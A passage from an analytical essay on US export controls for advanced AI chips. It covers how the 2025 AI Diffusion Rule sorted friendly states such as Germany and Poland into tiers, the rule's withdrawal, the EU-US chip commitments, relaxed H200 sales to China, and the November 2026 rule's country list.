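| Middle | All other countries | Licence, normally granted until the country reached its cap and refused after that |
| Bottom | 23 countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Licence, normally refused |

The top tier consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Ten of these are EU members. The other 17 EU members were in the middle tier: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 states that have joined since 2004.

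BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set conditions on sales to the 18, although the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced that "no restrictions" applied to them. The owner of the chips had to certify that it would not pass them to companies from outside the 18 without US permission, or rent them to such companies for training the largest models. The licence exception also depended on where the buyer had its headquarters, so a Polish company needed a licence for a data centre in Berlin, but a German company did not.

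The middle tier's cap of about 50,000 H100s per country was the same for Malta, with about half a million people, as for India, with 1.4 billion. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100% if it gave the US government security assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the cap. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) explain in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a paper for Poland's state-funded institute of international affairs, that companies in the middle tier could also apply for a certificate to buy around 320,000 advanced chips outside their country's cap. They add that top-tier companies with the worldwide authorisation for large data centre operators could place no more than 25% of their computing capacity in middle-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them.

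The Diffusion Rule also divided the EU's single market. A distributor can truck AI servers from Berlin to Poznań without a licence under EU law, but the rule would have treated the same journey as a re-export that needed US permission and, unless the order was small, counted against Poland's cap.

The table below compares how three US lists and the Wassenaar Arrangement treated eight states in January 2025.

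| State | Wassenaar participant | US country group | Exempt from the December 2024 equipment rule | Diffusion Rule tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | A:5 | Yes | Top |
| Poland | Yes | A:5 | Yes | Middle |
| Greece | Yes | A:5 | Yes | Middle |
| Switzerland | Yes | A:5 | Yes | Middle |
| South Korea | Yes | A:5 | No | Top |
| Taiwan | No | A:6 | No | Top |
| Israel | No | A:6 | No | Middle |
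| Singapore | No | A:6 | No | Middle |

The United States did not rank its friends on a single scale, as its treatment of South Korea and Taiwan shows most clearly. It kept the equipment rule in force for both because it wanted to stop their companies from supplying Chinese chip factories. But it also depended on their factories for AI chips and memory, which gave it a strong reason not to ration their access to finished AI chips.

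### What separated Germany from Poland

The White House described the favoured places as having "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems aligned with US security and foreign policy interests. BIS published no scores, and Wójtowicz and Zaręba call the classification unclear. They question the exclusion of Israel, Switzerland and so many EU members. Readers who want to know why these places were chosen have to test possible explanations against the list.

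**Legal rules** explain very little of the sorting. Germany was in the top tier and Poland in the middle tier, yet both apply the same regulation and the same Annex I. One of the few points on which the regulation lets members differ is whether an exporter's mere suspicion of a dangerous use triggers a licence requirement, and neither country has adopted this stricter rule. Austria has adopted it and was in the middle tier. National control lists don't explain the tiers either, since Belgium had none and was in the top tier. Finland was the only EU member that required its own licence for AI chips, so the other nine EU members in the top tier had no national control on them.

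Wassenaar membership does not explain the tiers any better. Of the 41 participants other than the United States, 17 were in the top tier, 23, including Portugal and Greece, were in the middle tier, and Russia was in the bottom tier. Taiwan, which has never been a participant, was in the top tier.

Differences in enforcement are a more plausible explanation, because two offices can apply the same law with very different care. US officials may have had confidential evidence that some authorities miss more diversion than others, but no public evidence shows that Portuguese or Slovenian officials do worse than Spanish or Irish ones. The audit found that BIS chose its own end-user checks largely by hand, which makes it doubtful that the bureau could have ranked 27 European licensing systems with much precision.

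Industry explains membership of the top tier better. The tier includes the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies the United States needs to make AI chips, and Belgium, home of the chip research centre imec. It also includes Ireland, which hosts large data centres for American technology companies. But Austria and Israel are outside it, although Austria makes chips and chipmaking equipment and Israel has one of the world's strongest chip design industries.

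Political alignment does not explain several of the placements. Poland is a NATO member that hosts US troops and spends a larger share of its national income on defence than almost any other ally, yet it was placed in the middle tier. So was Lithuania, which endured Chinese trade pressure after it let Taiwan open a representative office in 2021. Ireland is neutral but was placed in the top tier.

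The top tier most closely matched a group of states that cooperate on intelligence. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe this group, the Fourteen Eyes, whose agencies share intercepted communications. Its members are the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. All 13 foreign members were in the top tier. The tier's other five destinations were Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the last three are central to the chip supply chain.

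This would explain why Spain ranks above Portugal and Belgium above Austria, which no export control criterion explains. It does not prove that BIS consulted the intelligence list, since both lists may reflect the same long-standing trust. But the evidence suggests that the line followed old security ties and the chip industry much more closely than it followed anyone's export control law.

### The argument for partial trust

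The Diffusion Rule was a poor application of an argument that deserves a hearing in its own right. Supporters of limiting chips to states with only general controls can put it like this:

1. Hostile governments could do serious harm with large numbers of AI chips.
2. Chips sent to a friendly state can reach those governments through resale or rental.
3. General dual-use controls do little to prevent this.
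4. American officials cannot prevent it alone.
5. The United States should therefore limit the chips it sends to such states until they adopt matching controls.

The BIS rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites a US intelligence community assessment that AI could support advanced military uses and cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. European governments that have since agreed to license AI chips can hardly dispute this risk, but they can doubt that it was the only US motive. Wójtowicz and Zaręba see protectionist themes in the American reasoning, such as strengthening US economic power and ensuring that the world uses US technology. The rule itself begins from a statutory duty to maintain American leadership in technology.

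The evidence of leakage is substantial for South-East Asia, where Chinese companies have rented chips they could not buy and US officials suspect smuggling. The US government offered no public evidence of leakage for the EU's middle-tier members. According to Wójtowicz and Zaręba, Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips in early 2025, mostly in universities and research centres. They also wondered whether Washington had any way to stop fictitious companies from splitting a large purchase into small exempt orders. If that was a real danger, a national cap would have done little to prevent it.

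The claim that general controls are too weak was largely correct in January 2025. Annex I had no AI chip entry, the catch-all control depended on someone knowing about a military purpose, and EU law did not cover rentals. But these weaknesses applied equally to Germany and Poland, so the claim gives no reason to rank one above the other. Applied consistently, it would have put almost the whole EU in the middle tier.

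The strongest evidence for the argument concerns the need for allied help. Allen and Goldston concluded that the success of the US strategy depends on allies' ability to impose their own controls. They also found that allies generally have the legal power to control advanced chips outside the international lists, so a lack of authority cannot fully explain why their rules differ. An American official could fairly conclude that a government that could have listed AI chips but did not cared less about the problem, though a European official could answer that a second licence on top of the American one seemed like mere paperwork.

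Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected within days. They argued that selling advanced chips to the whole EU was in America's own interest, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Several states that have joined the EU since 2004 also protested, and Wójtowicz and Zaręba warned that the split between member states would damage the credibility of US digital diplomacy.

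They expected little practical harm at first. Poland's stock of 5,000 chips was only a tenth of the cap, and under the rule's text chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards it. The full 50,000 chips would probably also be enough to train a useful generative model. They expected the damage later, when private companies in capped countries could no longer build leading models and foreign operators put their data centres elsewhere.

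A narrower version of the argument still holds after these replies. It makes sense to give easier access to states that have their own export controls on AI chips, and to ask more of states from which chips leak. The licence exception of September 2024 gave easier access to states with their own controls, but for other goods. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government that gave assurances could get only a higher cap, while the top tier included states that had adopted no chip controls.

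### The withdrawal and the gap it left

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and partner governments had protested against the rule. The replacement took 18 months, during which the Trump administration dealt with governments one at a time. It began in the week of the announcement with an agreement on a large AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

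The withdrawal accidentally made some sales to Chinese companies easier. The 2023 rules had required a licence for the most powerful chips if the buyer had its headquarters in China, wherever it took delivery. The Diffusion Rule replaced this with a worldwide licence requirement and kept the headquarters test in its original provision only for weaker chips. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was no longer clear which provision covered a Chinese-owned buyer of H100s in Kuala Lumpur, for example. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traced this gap to the announcement of May 2025, and Washington moved to close it about a year later.

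In July 2025, Bloomberg reported a more targeted plan, a draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand, according to Stratfor's *Washington Targets Southeast Asia in AI Chip Export Crackdown* (2025). The draft was meant to curb suspected smuggling to China. BIS never issued it in that form, but both countries are among the five that now need licences under the November 2026 rule.

### Chips in the trade talks with the EU

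EU members gained equal treatment when the Diffusion Rule ended, and chips then became part of the EU's trade negotiations with the United States. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would try to make chip exports to the EU easier once the requirements were in place.

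At roughly $30,000 a chip, $40 billion would buy about 1.3 million chips, more than 25 times the January cap for a single middle-tier country. Unlike the January rule, the statement made no distinction between Germany and Poland. But it is a political commitment and does not bind European companies, which make most of the purchases. It also left open which security requirements the EU would adopt and who would decide whether they were good enough.

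The EU's AI chip entry was under way before the deal. The member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025, three months before the joint statement, that they had accepted the new controls. American pressure may well have influenced their decision. The entry only partly matches the American position.

Washington has also kept the option of forcing allies to align. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged allies to adopt US controls and not to supply what American companies could no longer sell. It recommended using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against allies that did. In 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would set allied governments a deadline to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, after which the United States would extend its own controls to their companies. The main targets are the Netherlands and Japan, which were both in the top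 tier. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if the outgoing Congress has not passed it, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a growing use of export controls, which had mainly served national security, as a general tool of foreign policy. This shift makes it harder for a partner to earn trust through its licensing record alone. A European government could improve its controls and still find its access to chips tied to a tariff dispute.

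### H200 sales to China

European officials gained a new reason to object to American demands in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. President Trump had announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Among the rule's conditions, the chips must already be on sale in the United States, and a company's shipments to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

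The H200 matches the H100 in processing performance and has faster memory, so it is far above the EU's licensing threshold. A year after the Biden administration proposed to ration such chips for Poland, the Trump administration was willing to consider sales to China.

The change weakens the first premise of the argument for partial trust, at least as the US government had applied it. If a Chinese cloud company can be a suitable buyer of H200s, it is difficult to explain why a friendly state must prove that none of its H200s would ever reach such a company. American officials can partly justify the difference because they review each sale to China, whereas smuggled chips escape review, and because Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remain outside the relaxed policy. The policy may also have led to few sales. Chinese authorities discouraged purchases early in 2026, and Nvidia's forecast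 in August still assumed no data centre revenue from China.

Because of the relaxed policy, European licensing authorities can also no longer point to a general American refusal. A Dutch or German authority that receives an application to send H200 servers to China must make its own assessment under the criteria in the EU regulation.

### How friendly states stand in December 2026

The November 2026 rule formally abolished the tiers and caps. For most purposes it returned to the country groups, requiring licences for AI chips bound for D:1, D:4 and D:5. Poland and Germany are therefore treated alike again. A buyer in either country needs no US licence merely because of its location, but is subject to the worldwide limit on data centres that serve Chinese and other restricted companies.

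The bureau added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that officials chose them because of the risk that chips would reach China. These five now fit the description of a partial ally better than any EU member does. Singapore, for example, draws on the international control lists, belongs to country group A:6 and was among the first signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure AI supply chains, in December 2025.

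Malaysia's case shows that a government cannot secure access to American AI chips by changing its laws. In July 2025, four months before the EU's first entry took effect, Malaysia began to require a permit for exports and transit of these chips. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister also announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS still put Malaysia on the list. The listing is defensible if chips were still leaking, since a permit requirement is only as good as the checks behind it.

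The bureau also distinguishes between companies within the five countries. A data centre in Johor is exempt if it belongs to an American company but not if it belongs to a Malaysian one. For the United Arab Emirates, Holland & Knight describes a similar exception for certain preapproved companies.

Wassenaar membership has gained a small role in the new system. Factories that make advanced chips face a licence requirement for designs from companies that are not "authorized". Holland & Knight explains that a designer can qualify only if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country belonging to A:1 or A:5. Israeli companies cannot qualify unless BIS has already approved them individually, which will hurt a country with so many chip designers. On the established group lists, Cyprus and Malta are outside both groups too, so designers headquartered there cannot qualify either, though those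 in the other 25 EU countries can.

The list of five can also grow. The Commerce Secretary may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman. The Vanguard USA reports that the department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond by restricting imports or putting companies on the Entity List. Neither account mentions an exemption for EU members. If the Secretary added one of them, European distributors would again need American permission for a shipment within the EU that EU law does not restrict.
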